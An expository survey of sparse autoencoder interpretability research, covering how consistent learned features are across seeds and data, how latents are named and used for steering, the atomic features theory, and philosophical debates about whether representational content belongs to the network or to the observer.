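Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of foreign words. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder might never learn that the country-name category was available. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local minima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. The seed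 affects which one training reaches.

The other settings affect how much the seed matters. Agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Agreement was also higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones, and earlier researchers had reported more than 90 per cent agreement for small ReLU dictionaries trained on GPT-2.

The amount of training data also has a large effect on which features an autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million vectors, compared with 29 per cent after 50 million. But even the autoencoder trained on 5 million preserved the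 model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well long before its features stop changing with more data.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they argue that researchers can get consistent features with the right design and should routinely report consistency. In an artificial test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, a TopK autoencoder recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. On a language model's activations, separate TopK runs reached an average similarity of 0.80. A uniqueness theorem from earlier work on sparse dictionaries gives reason to expect such agreement under certain conditions.

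The 0.80 and the 30 per cent are compatible, because the first is an average similarity and the second is the share of latents above a threshold. If 36 latents in 100 matched perfectly and the other 64 had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.80, but only 36 per cent would count as shared. If all 100 had a similarity of 0.80, the average would be the same, but all would count. Song and colleagues also compare only the decoder's directions, while Paulo and Belrose require the encoder's to match as well. The two groups do disagree about design, because Song and colleagues favour TopK, while Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than ReLU. Researchers could resolve some of this by reporting both measures for the same autoencoders.

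Another reply is that the latents that change between seeds may not matter much. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that these latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall within small, reproducible groups of dimensions. On this account, different runs yield the same regions of activation space but different directions within them. The regions would then be better candidates than the individual latents for the model's own features.

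### What each design can pick out

An autoencoder's design limits how its latents can divide up inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out these limits in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* by treating a human concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it.

Each latent in a ReLU autoencoder is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. On the earlier line, with a poodle at 0, a husky at 6, a wolfdog at 8 and a wolf at 10, a latent with a threshold at 7 can pick out the wolfdog and the wolf together, but no single latent can pick out the wolfdog alone. Two latents can do so jointly if one is active above 7 and the other below 9, since only the wolfdog activates both. No number of latents combined this way can pick out the poodle and the wolf without the husky, because the region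 where all of them are active includes everything between any two points in it.

Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. A dog latent with a score of 5 is active only if 5 is among the *k* highest scores. Zhang and colleagues, citing work by Hindupur and colleagues, note that a TopK latent's region can therefore be oddly shaped and even consist of separate pieces. Switching from ReLU to TopK changes both how well the autoencoder reconstructs photographs and which groups of them a single latent can represent.

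Both designs build activation vectors from straight directions, which is awkward if the network represents a property as a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. (They use "manifold" loosely to mean a curve or a curved surface.) The curves seem to affect the model's predictions, which changed gradually when the researchers moved its activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday.

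An autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. A few latents can be active together along its whole length, with their relative strengths indicating the position on the curve, or different latents can cover different stretches, which the researchers call tiling. In a simulation with known shapes, the number of active latents determined which of these happened. With about four active, a compact group of latents covered each shape. With fewer, the shapes were split across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents were active and each became less specific. The researchers found that autoencoders in practice tend to mix the two.

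Tiling may explain some of the differences between seeds. One run might divide temperatures at 0 and 15 degrees and another at 8 and 20, and both could reconstruct the activations equally well. This is a closer parallel to James's star than splitting or absorption, since nothing in the network favors either division. A researcher who reported a "mild weather" feature from one run would be attributing to the network a boundary that came only from the autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation suits gradual properties best, and it is harder to see how it would apply to a latent for Supreme Court citations.

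### Autoencoders with random parts

If a dictionary describes the network's own features, it should do better on the usual tests than one made of random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with three kinds of partly random autoencoder. In one, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. In the third, they let the directions move during training but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

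| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept in a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are so close that a high score on any of these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. Close scores do not show that its features are random, because the partly random versions, even the third kind, still learned a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any useful one, but a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to the random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the useful one. Training can therefore turn random directions into moderately useful ones while staying within the limit.

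The same researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variation in the data. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation, so comparing their reconstructions would not have identified the design that found the most features.

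The artificial features pointed in random directions and occurred independently, which a real network's features probably do not, so the failure rate for language models could be higher or lower. The result still shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well with a mostly wrong dictionary. It also supports Song and colleagues' preference for TopK, at least when features are straight directions.

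### How latents get their names

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model name them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes the basic method. A program collects texts that activate a latent strongly and others that activate it weakly or not at all. The language model receives both groups and identifies what the texts in the first have in common. The resulting names include "Byzantine Empire", "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "something that ends in 'it'".

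To score a name, the program gives a language model the description and some new texts, and has it predict which texts will activate the latent. The score is the proportion of correct predictions. For each latent, Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72.

A latent's name can score well even if the latent misses part of the category. Suppose a latent is active on all dogs except huskies, and the test uses 100 photographs that activate it and 100 that do not. If only one of the photographs that do not activate it shows a husky, the name "dog" gives 199 correct predictions out of 200. Absorption can therefore leave a large gap in what the latent covers without lowering the score much.

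Zhang and colleagues also point out that finding a latent for a concept and finding a concept for a latent are separate problems. Someone looking for a tiger latent may find one that is active on every tiger in the collection, but the same latent may also be active on every car. They add that a latent is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary, since *tiger or car* is a single set for the autoencoder. That set looks like a mixture to people for the same reason that "lusky" does.

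The scores favour familiar categories, because a language model has to write its descriptions in existing words, and a familiar category takes only a few. Suppose half of a dictionary's 1,000 latents match familiar categories, and a researcher keeps only the latents with high scores. If 90 per cent of the familiar latents pass and 20 per cent of the others do, she keeps 450 familiar latents and 100 unfamiliar ones. More than four fifths of her list would then be familiar, compared with half of the dictionary. She might conclude that the network thinks much as people do, even though her filter produced most of the resemblance.

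These percentages are invented, and measuring the real effect would require a way to recognise unfamiliar features without naming them. But researchers use readability scores to compare whole autoencoders, so the filter can influence which designs and training methods they adopt. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, compared random samples of activation vectors with samples whose vectors were chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. The varied samples gave more readable latents in 79 per cent of comparisons, but the random ones generally gave better reconstructions. A researcher who chose her data by readability would therefore generally get latents that are easier to name but a less accurate account of the network's activations.

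Latents that look like failures can be informative. Many autoencoders have dense latents, which are active on a large proportion of inputs, and researchers suspected that these were side effects of training. Later experiments linked many of them to specific functions, such as tracking a word's position in the text, marking parts of speech and regulating the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. When the experimenters removed the part of activation space that the dense latents covered and trained new autoencoders on the rest, few dense latents appeared. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the network. Someone who kept only latents with a clear topic might have discarded them.

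### Readable latents and useful ones

If readable latents were the parts that the network uses, changing them should be a good way to change its behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 autoencoders spanning three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each autoencoder a readability score like the one described above and a score for steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. For example, steering with a latent for cake is meant to make the model talk about cake when asked about its favourite food.

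Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on three points: whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5,

and a zero on any point makes the whole score zero, so an answer that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question gets no credit.

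The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of autoencoders, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. The result was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The association was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 latents active at once, and close to zero or slightly negative among the least sparse.

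Not every latent is suitable for steering, so the researchers also selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering scores by about 52 per cent over the best existing selection method, but the scores were then no longer associated with readability. Bhalla and colleagues offer one possible reason why readable latents often steer badly. If a latent covers only a short stretch of a curve, adding more of its direction pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it.

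Steering tests depend on human categories, because the rating for the concept is based on the latent's written description. A latent that strongly affected the model in a way the description missed would score poorly. This should favour readable latents, which makes the weak association more striking. However, the comparison was between whole autoencoders, so it does not show how well readability predicts an individual latent's usefulness.

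Peng, Movva and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for steering. They point out that most of the negative results come from tasks in which someone has already chosen a concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions a basketball player or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In one comparison on 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's own activations. This is expected because the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked better than using an autoencoder.

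They argue that autoencoders are much more useful when the researcher does not know which concept she needs. She might want to know what makes people click on news headlines, or what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. An autoencoder gives her a list of candidates to check. For the rigged wolf classifier, the list might include a snow latent, even if the auditor had not thought of snow.

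Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to her question. The concept itself may be familiar, like snow, or like surprise if that turned out to explain clicks on headlines. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language. Their argument therefore supports using autoencoders to find which human category matters in a particular network, but a category that no description fits could still be in the dictionary and get a low score at the naming stage.

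## Could there be one correct set of features to find?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features, and Leask and colleagues doubt that the method can find a unique and complete list of them. Either no such list exists, or each autoencoder recovers only part of it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues make the strongest current case for the second possibility. They prove that a network meeting certain conditions has only one efficient list of features, which they call atoms, and they test three predictions of the theory on two models.

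### One efficient dictionary

The theory writes the sum of feature directions in a shorter form:

f(x) = Az(x).

*A* is a table whose columns are the atoms' directions, and *z*(*x*) lists how strongly each atom is present in the input *x*. There are *M* atoms, and at most *K* of them are present in any one input. *M* can be far larger than the number of neurons, but *K* has to be small.

Peng and colleagues also assume that two different descriptions never produce the same vector. In symbols, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed positive number. The difference between two descriptions that each use *K* atoms has at most 2*K* non-zero entries, so the inequality applies to it. If both descriptions gave the same vector, *A* times their difference would be zero, so the difference would be zero and the descriptions would be identical.

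Suppose a second dictionary also rebuilds every activation vector exactly. According to the theorem, it cannot describe every input with fewer than *K* entries. If it has fewer than *M* entries in total, it must use at least 2*K* of them on some input. If it has exactly *M* entries and never needs more than *K* on any input, it is the same dictionary in a different order. Larger dictionaries that use *K* entries or more are still possible, since anyone can add redundant entries.

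The proof relies on the fact that finitely many lines cannot cover a plane. Suppose *K* is 2 and photographs show dogs and snow in every proportion, so that their activation vectors spread over a plane. The rival has only finitely many pairs of entries, so a single pair must span the whole plane. Another pair must span the plane of dogs and grass. The two planes meet only along the dog direction, so the two pairs must share an entry that points that way. The same argument works for every other atom.

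Ruling out smaller rivals takes a longer argument. The researchers link each atom to the rival entries that describe it, then show that if the rival always uses fewer than 2*K* entries, each atom can be paired with a different linked entry, so the rival must have at least *M* entries. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions, and they provide proofs that a computer can check.

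The theorem also requires rich inputs, meaning that every combination of *K* atoms must occur, and in more proportions than any finite set of fixed mixtures could cover. The coloured shapes in Leask and colleagues' illustration are not rich, because each picture has exactly one colour and one shape, so the theorem does not rule out their dictionary of nine combinations. Strictly speaking, no finite collection of texts is rich either, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every text would need only one entry at a time, although it would explain nothing. The theorem therefore describes an idealised network with endlessly varied inputs.

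Within that ideal, the way a network adds its directions together can give a reason to prefer some properties to others, even though logic does not. Watanabe's argument gave no reason to prefer "tame" to "lusky". But suppose a network represents a husky as canine plus tame, a wolf as canine alone and a cat as tame alone. A dictionary containing only *canine* and *lusky* could not rebuild the cat's vector, because a cat is neither.

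*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate theory, which also proves that sparse descriptions are unique under certain conditions. It defines atoms using a modified inner product, the operation that determines lengths and angles, so its atoms may differ from those of Peng and colleagues.

### What a small dictionary keeps

Nobody knows how many atoms a real network has, and an autoencoder probably has room for only some of them. Peng and colleagues explain what it should learn by imagining someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from her window every day. If she could use only a few words, she might invent "sidewalktree". She would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own.

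| Scene | With "tree" and "sidewalk" | With "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| Tree by a sidewalk | 2 words | 1 word |
| Tree alone | 1 word | 2 words |
| Sidewalk alone | 1 word | needs a third word |

The invented word saves effort only while trees and sidewalks appear together. Someone who also walks in the woods and through car parks does better with the ordinary words. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, she could not use what she saw to separate them, and the researchers accept that an autoencoder could not separate such atoms either.

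They also point out that nearly all languages have words for concepts such as "river", "knee" and "green", and suggest that a similar pressure could explain this. The comparison is loose, because speakers of different languages also have similar bodies and needs. "Green" is also an awkward example, since Vietnamese uses one everyday word, *xanh*, for both green and blue.

The formal version of the argument is called the recovery principle. Let *p* be the share of inputs in which an atom is present, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the *m* most common. An autoencoder with *m* entries approximately recovers the atom if

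p ≥ C × T(m),

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on the number of atoms or entries. If *C* were 2 and *T*(*m*) were 0.01, for example, the autoencoder would recover every atom present in at least 2 per cent of inputs. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and rarer atoms qualify. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct its data nearly as well as possible and use the right limit on active entries, namely *K*.

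The guarantee is weak. If the share of the *i*-th most common atom falls in proportion to 1/*i*², quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the guaranteed number of atoms. In simulations with known atoms, autoencoders recovered far more of them than the theorem guarantees.

Nested categories need separate treatment, because every dog is an animal and so *dog* never occurs without *animal*. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the principle for families with one parent and two children. In that case the atoms' directions are no longer unique. An input with *animal* at strength 3 and *dog* at strength 2 has two equally short descriptions:

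3 × animal + 2 × dog = 5 × animal + 2 × (dog − animal).

In both descriptions, the same entries are active on the same inputs. So for nested categories, the theory determines which inputs activate an atom but not the atom's exact direction. Many everyday categories are nested, so this is a significant exception to the claim that there is one correct set of directions.

### Three predictions

If the theory is right, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Large enough dictionaries should also contain both parent features and their children, even if the parent is absent at intermediate sizes.

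Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so a search engine can look for texts with similar vectors. The researchers collected about 90 million vectors from questions, answers and other texts in 13 datasets, and trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 entries.

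They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose used to compare seeds, and allowed each direction only one partner. An entry was persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. For comparison, they also retrained some of the Gemini autoencoders with a different seed.

| Entries | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) | Matched across two seeds (Gemini) |
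|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Chance cannot explain these matches, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that similar. Despite feature splitting, about 70 per cent of the entries at size 4,096 persisted through five doublings. When the researchers compared entries by when they were active instead of by direction, 60 per cent of the Gemini entries and 66 per cent of the Nemotron entries persisted.

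Agreement between seeds is not enough to identify an atom. In the smallest dictionary, with 512 entries, two runs agreed on 92 per cent of their directions, but only 59 per cent of the directions persisted as the dictionary grew. The rest were reproducible but apparently depended on the dictionary's size. At 32,768 entries, nearly half the directions changed with the seed. Under the theory, many of these could be due to rare atoms that the autoencoder had not yet recovered, and persistent entries did tend to be the more common ones. But any method would estimate common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so this only mildly supports the existence of atoms.

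To test the second prediction, the researchers divided their datasets in several ways, such as by whether they contained Wikipedia text. Autoencoder dictionaries with 16,384 entries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions across training sets. Principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible, shared at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent. So the autoencoders' features depend much less on the data than principal components do. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular and features do not. Comparing the centres of clusters found in each dataset would have been a harder test.

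For the third prediction, the researchers chose hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They looked for the single entry that best detected each category. On average, detection at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues use pets to explain why a parent might disappear and return. With one entry, an autoencoder learns a blend of *pet*, *cat* and *dog* that is active on every pet. With two, it learns *pet-and-cat* and *pet-and-dog*, and neither is active on all pets. With three, it can learn *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately. They call the blends molecules. In the Gemini model, the entry that best detected words beginning with A followed this pattern. The table shows what share of the words with each opening activated it.

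| Entries | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Chanin and colleagues called this gap absorption, and here it closes again at the largest size. But the two smaller dictionaries could use only 32 entries at a time, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers gave smaller dictionaries the same limit of 128, the dip in detecting the parent disappeared. The 32-entry limit therefore seems to have caused most of the splitting, and the splitting could be fixed without a larger dictionary.

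The dependence on sparsity also makes the theory harder to refute. Nobody knows *K* for a real network, so a defender can blame a failed prediction on the wrong sparsity limit. Peng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's large dictionaries, in which related features point in similar directions, contain molecules because their sparsity penalty was too strong. They have some evidence that larger budgets reduce this similarity. Among the Gemini entries for words beginning with A, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 at 32,768 entries to 0.01 at 131,072, though the number of active entries also rose. An independent estimate of *K* would make the explanation much easier to test.

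### Atoms of human text

The theorem cannot show that any network has atoms, because it assumes that sparse, additive structure exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could doubt this assumption because the conclusion is so strong. Their tests provide some evidence for it, but only in embedding models, and they propose testing the internal activations of language models next.

That step matters because an embedding is the model's final output, so researchers cannot change an entry and observe the effect on later layers. In a language model, they could switch off persistent and non-persistent entries that were equally common and equally strong, and compare the effects. If persistent entries are the network's own features, switching them off should change its behaviour in more specific ways. Until someone does this, the tests show that some directions are stable, but not that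 a model computes with them.

Even a unique dictionary could consist of human categories. In the researchers' example, the variety of scenes outside the window separates "tree" from "sidewalk", and for a language model those scenes are texts that people wrote. One entry in the 131,072-entry Gemini dictionary responds to the notice on American food labels that daily values assume a 2,000-calorie diet. This may well be a real feature of the model, but it exists because regulators and manufacturers keep repeating that notice.

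The test with cities gives stronger evidence. The researchers found dictionary entries for continents when they asked the models which continent a city was in. Without that question, no dictionary of any size detected continents reliably. The boundary between Europe and Asia is a human convention, and here too people had to ask about continents before the category showed up in the vectors.

The species hierarchy is better evidence for divisions that do not depend on people, since it partly reflects descent. But the models learned about species from text that already used biologists' names for the groups. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, also predicts that different embedding models will share features. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have about 11,000 entries whose activity matches at a correlation of 0.7. Shared human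 text could explain much of this overlap, as it could in other cases of convergence between models.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq gives an example of a model whose features could not all fit into one dictionary, even though each feature has its own direction. The model has a thousand features for animals, such as elephant and parrot, in a part of its activation space with only fifty dimensions. Each dimension corresponds to an attribute, such as size or furriness, so each animal's direction is a mixture of attributes.

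Some of the model's circuits, the sets of weights that carry out particular tasks, read the animal directions. For example, one might look up facts about elephants. Other circuits read the attribute directions. One might use furriness to work out whether someone with an allergy is at risk, and another might use the size direction for houses and economies too. Both the animal directions and the attribute directions meet the definition of a model's own feature.

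A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Suppose the bear direction is 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. A text about a bear then has the activation vector (0.8, 0.6). A researcher can describe it as one unit of *bear*, or as 0.8 of *size* and 0.6 of *furriness*. If she adds the two descriptions together, she gets (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual vector. Halving every strength fixes the total, but then her dictionary lists *bear* at 0.5 when the circuit that reads the bear direction receives 1.

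A researcher could choose one set, but then some circuits would be hard to understand. If the dictionary contained only animals, a circuit that reads size would have small connections to a thousand entries. A circuit that stores a fact about cats would connect to fifty entries if the dictionary contained only attributes.

The example depends on the distinction between linear accessibility and linear representation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), by the same three researchers as the atomic theory, makes this distinction precise. Linear accessibility means that a later layer can read each feature with a weighted sum. Linear representation means that the activation vector is the sum of all the features. In Bushnaq's model, all 1,050 features are linearly accessible, but the activation vector is not their sum. The 2026 paper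 assumes linear representation throughout and leaves open when features could be linearly accessible without it.

One reply to Bushnaq is that the attributes are the real units, and an elephant is just a common combination of them. Without the attributes, the model would have no elephant label left. Bushnaq answers that anyone could say the same of neurons, since every feature is a combination of neurons, yet a description in terms of neurons explains very little. On this view, the elephant direction is special because circuits read it.

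The example does not contradict the uniqueness theorem. Suppose each text mentions at most three animals. The animal dictionary then has 1,000 entries and uses at most three at a time, while the attribute dictionary has only 50 but may use all of them. The theorem allows a smaller dictionary if it uses at least twice as many entries at once, which here means six, and the attribute dictionary can use far more than that. If the texts were rich enough, the theorem would identify the animals as the atoms. But the allergy circuit would still read furriness, so the one efficient dictionary would be incomplete, leaving out features that the model uses.

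Bushnaq's model is imaginary, but he expects real models to resemble it because he sees little reason for a network's many circuits to share one set of directions. He suggests first splitting the network's weights into simple circuits, then checking which directions each circuit reads and writes. If nearly all the circuits in a real layer used the same sparse dictionary, his objection would be much weaker.

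### Knowledge without a feature

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made a broader objection in 2024. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but disputed what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions and that people can understand what each direction means by itself. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely.

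Smith doubted that the world comes divided into simple concepts for the directions to match. He asked whether *dog* is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether *greyhound* is simpler. A reasonable answer under the atomic theory is that a large dictionary can contain both. The theory requires only that the network encode each concept as a separate part of a sparse sum, even if the concept is not simple in itself.

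He also pointed out that some useful directions might make no sense in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might do something similar. A researcher who looked at the texts that activated the counter most strongly might see no pattern, because its meaning comes from how the rest of the computation uses it. This is an objection to how researchers name features, and the counter could still be an atom.

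Smith's argument about tacit representation, which he took from Daniel Dennett, goes further. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a line of code might. It represents the rule tacitly if it behaves as the rule requires without any such part. Suppose a network chooses a knight's move by using an internal chessboard. Something still has to work out how knights move on that board. If this always took another stored rule, and something else to apply it, the chain would never end, so at some point the network must act correctly without applying a stored rule.

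AlphaZero may be one case. It may prefer a move because it searched through many continuations and found that this move led to better positions. The program must register its choice somewhere, but it may not store a reason for it. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights, so the example shows only that such knowledge is possible. He also gives the example of animals, which behave in ways that tend to spread their genes, though few have any internal representation of that goal. If a model pursued a goal in the same way, an auditor could read a complete list of its features without finding the goal.

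This is also an objection to completeness, but for a different reason from Bushnaq's. The atoms could account for everything in an activation vector and still leave out how the network turns one vector into the next. In the Othello network, for example, researchers found directions for the discs on the board. The rule for capturing discs might exist only in the weights that update those directions, in which case no dictionary of activations would include it.

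In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that its general argument was correct and that he should have been more confident. He would now say outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He thinks versions in which each feature has a meaning people can understand could probably never have worked, because they risk an endless chain of explanations. If a model understands dogs by activating a dog feature, someone still has to explain how the feature understands dogs.

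This argument works against treating features as small inner interpreters. It is weaker against the atomic theory, which doesn't involve understanding and requires only a sparse sum of features. Smith finds a model of atomic features more defensible if it leaves open what the atoms mean, though he remains sceptical of it. When he published the essay, he noted that strong versions of the hypothesis predict a fixed set of features on which wide, well-tuned autoencoders should converge, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Peng and colleagues have since found partial convergence in two embedding models, but many dictionary entries appeared or disappeared when the dictionary's size or the random seed changed.

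## Does the carving belong to the representation or to the observer?

Even if a dictionary entry reappeared at every size and with every seed, researchers could still disagree about what they had found. Suppose the entry is active on photographs of dogs. Someone who calls it a dog feature claims both that the network groups those photographs together and that the grouping is about dogs. Philosophers disagree about what could make these claims true. Some think the observer supplies the grouping and its meaning, while others think the system supplies them through what its internal states do. Daniel Dennett held that patterns are objective, but that several descriptions can capture them and people's interests influence which one they use.

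### Searle's wall

John Searle distinguished features that things have regardless of anyone's attitude, such as the mass of a chair, from features that exist only relative to people, such as being a chair. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), he put computation in the second group, arguing that a chip's voltages count as zeros and ones only because people treat them that way. He suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure.

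If Searle is right, a network's division between dogs and wolves is like the Big Dipper. The activation vectors have their positions regardless of who is looking, and an observer draws the lines between them. Some descriptions could still be wrong. Calling a screwdriver a spoon is a mistake, even though it is a screwdriver only because people make and use it as one.

The wall matches WordStar only because an observer pairs them afterwards, by recording, say, a minute of molecular movement and matching each moment to a step of the program. If a typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have displayed a different letter, but the observer's list covers only what the wall actually did. In the 1990s David Chalmers and others argued that a system runs a program only if its states would also have changed in the right way for other inputs. Searle had already accepted that a stricter definition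 might exclude the wall, but he thought someone would still have to assign the zeros and ones.

Engineers designed the chip that runs a trained network so that its voltages stand for numbers, and nobody disputes what the activations are. People disagree about whether those numbers are also divided into categories, such as dogs and wolves, before a researcher describes them that way.

### Dogs and badly lit horses

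Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that it is not enough to say that a state represents whatever causes it, which would be a simple way to locate the division in the system. Suppose a state in the animal network is active on all of 100 photographs of dogs, on 80 of 100 photographs of horses at dusk, and on none of 100 photographs of horses in daylight. Most people would say that the state represents dogs and that the 80 activations on horses are errors. But someone could also say that it represents *dog or badly lit horse*, in which case those 80 activations are correct.

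The second description correlates better with the state's activity. "Dog" correctly predicts whether the state is active for 220 of the 300 photographs, and "dog or badly lit horse" does so for 280. If a state's content depended only on what causes it, anything that regularly triggered the state would become part of what it represented, and the network could never mistake a horse for a dog. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the rival content is a disjunction, an "or" statement.

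Landau and Keren (2026) describe a related difficulty in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If a viewer's internal state correlates with a dog, it also correlates with every link in the causal chain between them, including the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. Similarly, a network's state could represent the dog, the light that reached the camera or an arrangement of pixels.

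Similar cases occur in real models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a latent from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge. Other bridges can activate it too. Counting the texts that activate it would not show whether it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfires, or represents a wider class of bridges of which the Golden Gate is the strongest example.

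### Content from function

Ruth Millikan (1984) and Fred Dretske (1988) tied a representation's content to its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, a state may respond to both dogs and badly lit horses but have the function of detecting only dogs. If training kept the state because it helped the network label dogs correctly, then its function is to detect dogs. Its response to a badly lit horse is an error and doesn't change that function, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping.

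Chalmers sorts the main theories of content by whether they rely on information or use. Information concerns what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. Use concerns what the state causes. If amplifying a state makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the state represents cats. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has. He reports a trend towards theories that combine the two.

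Function does not always determine a single content either. A frog that snaps at a fly-sized pellet may have represented it as food and been wrong, or represented it as a small, dark, moving thing and been right. Millikan favoured food, because the frog's digestion benefits only if the object is food. Other philosophers, such as Karen Neander, favoured the small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to.

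The rigged wolf classifier has the same problem. Suppose one of its states is active on snow and the output stage uses that state to answer "wolf". The answer is right only if the animal is a wolf, so on Millikan's approach the state represents wolves and misrepresents a husky in snow as a wolf. On the other approach, the state correctly represents snow, and the mistake comes later, when the output stage treats snow as a sign of a wolf. A state with more uses has fewer plausible contents. If the network also used this state to predict the weather, for example, "snow" would explain both uses and "wolf" only one.

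Searle would object that functions are relative to observers too. On his view, nature contains the heart's pumping and its effect on survival, and people add the idea that the heart is *for* survival. Defenders of function can answer that a function requires only a causal history, in which today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped. Training gives a network a comparable history. Each weight has its present value because of how earlier values affected the loss, whether or not anyone observed the training.

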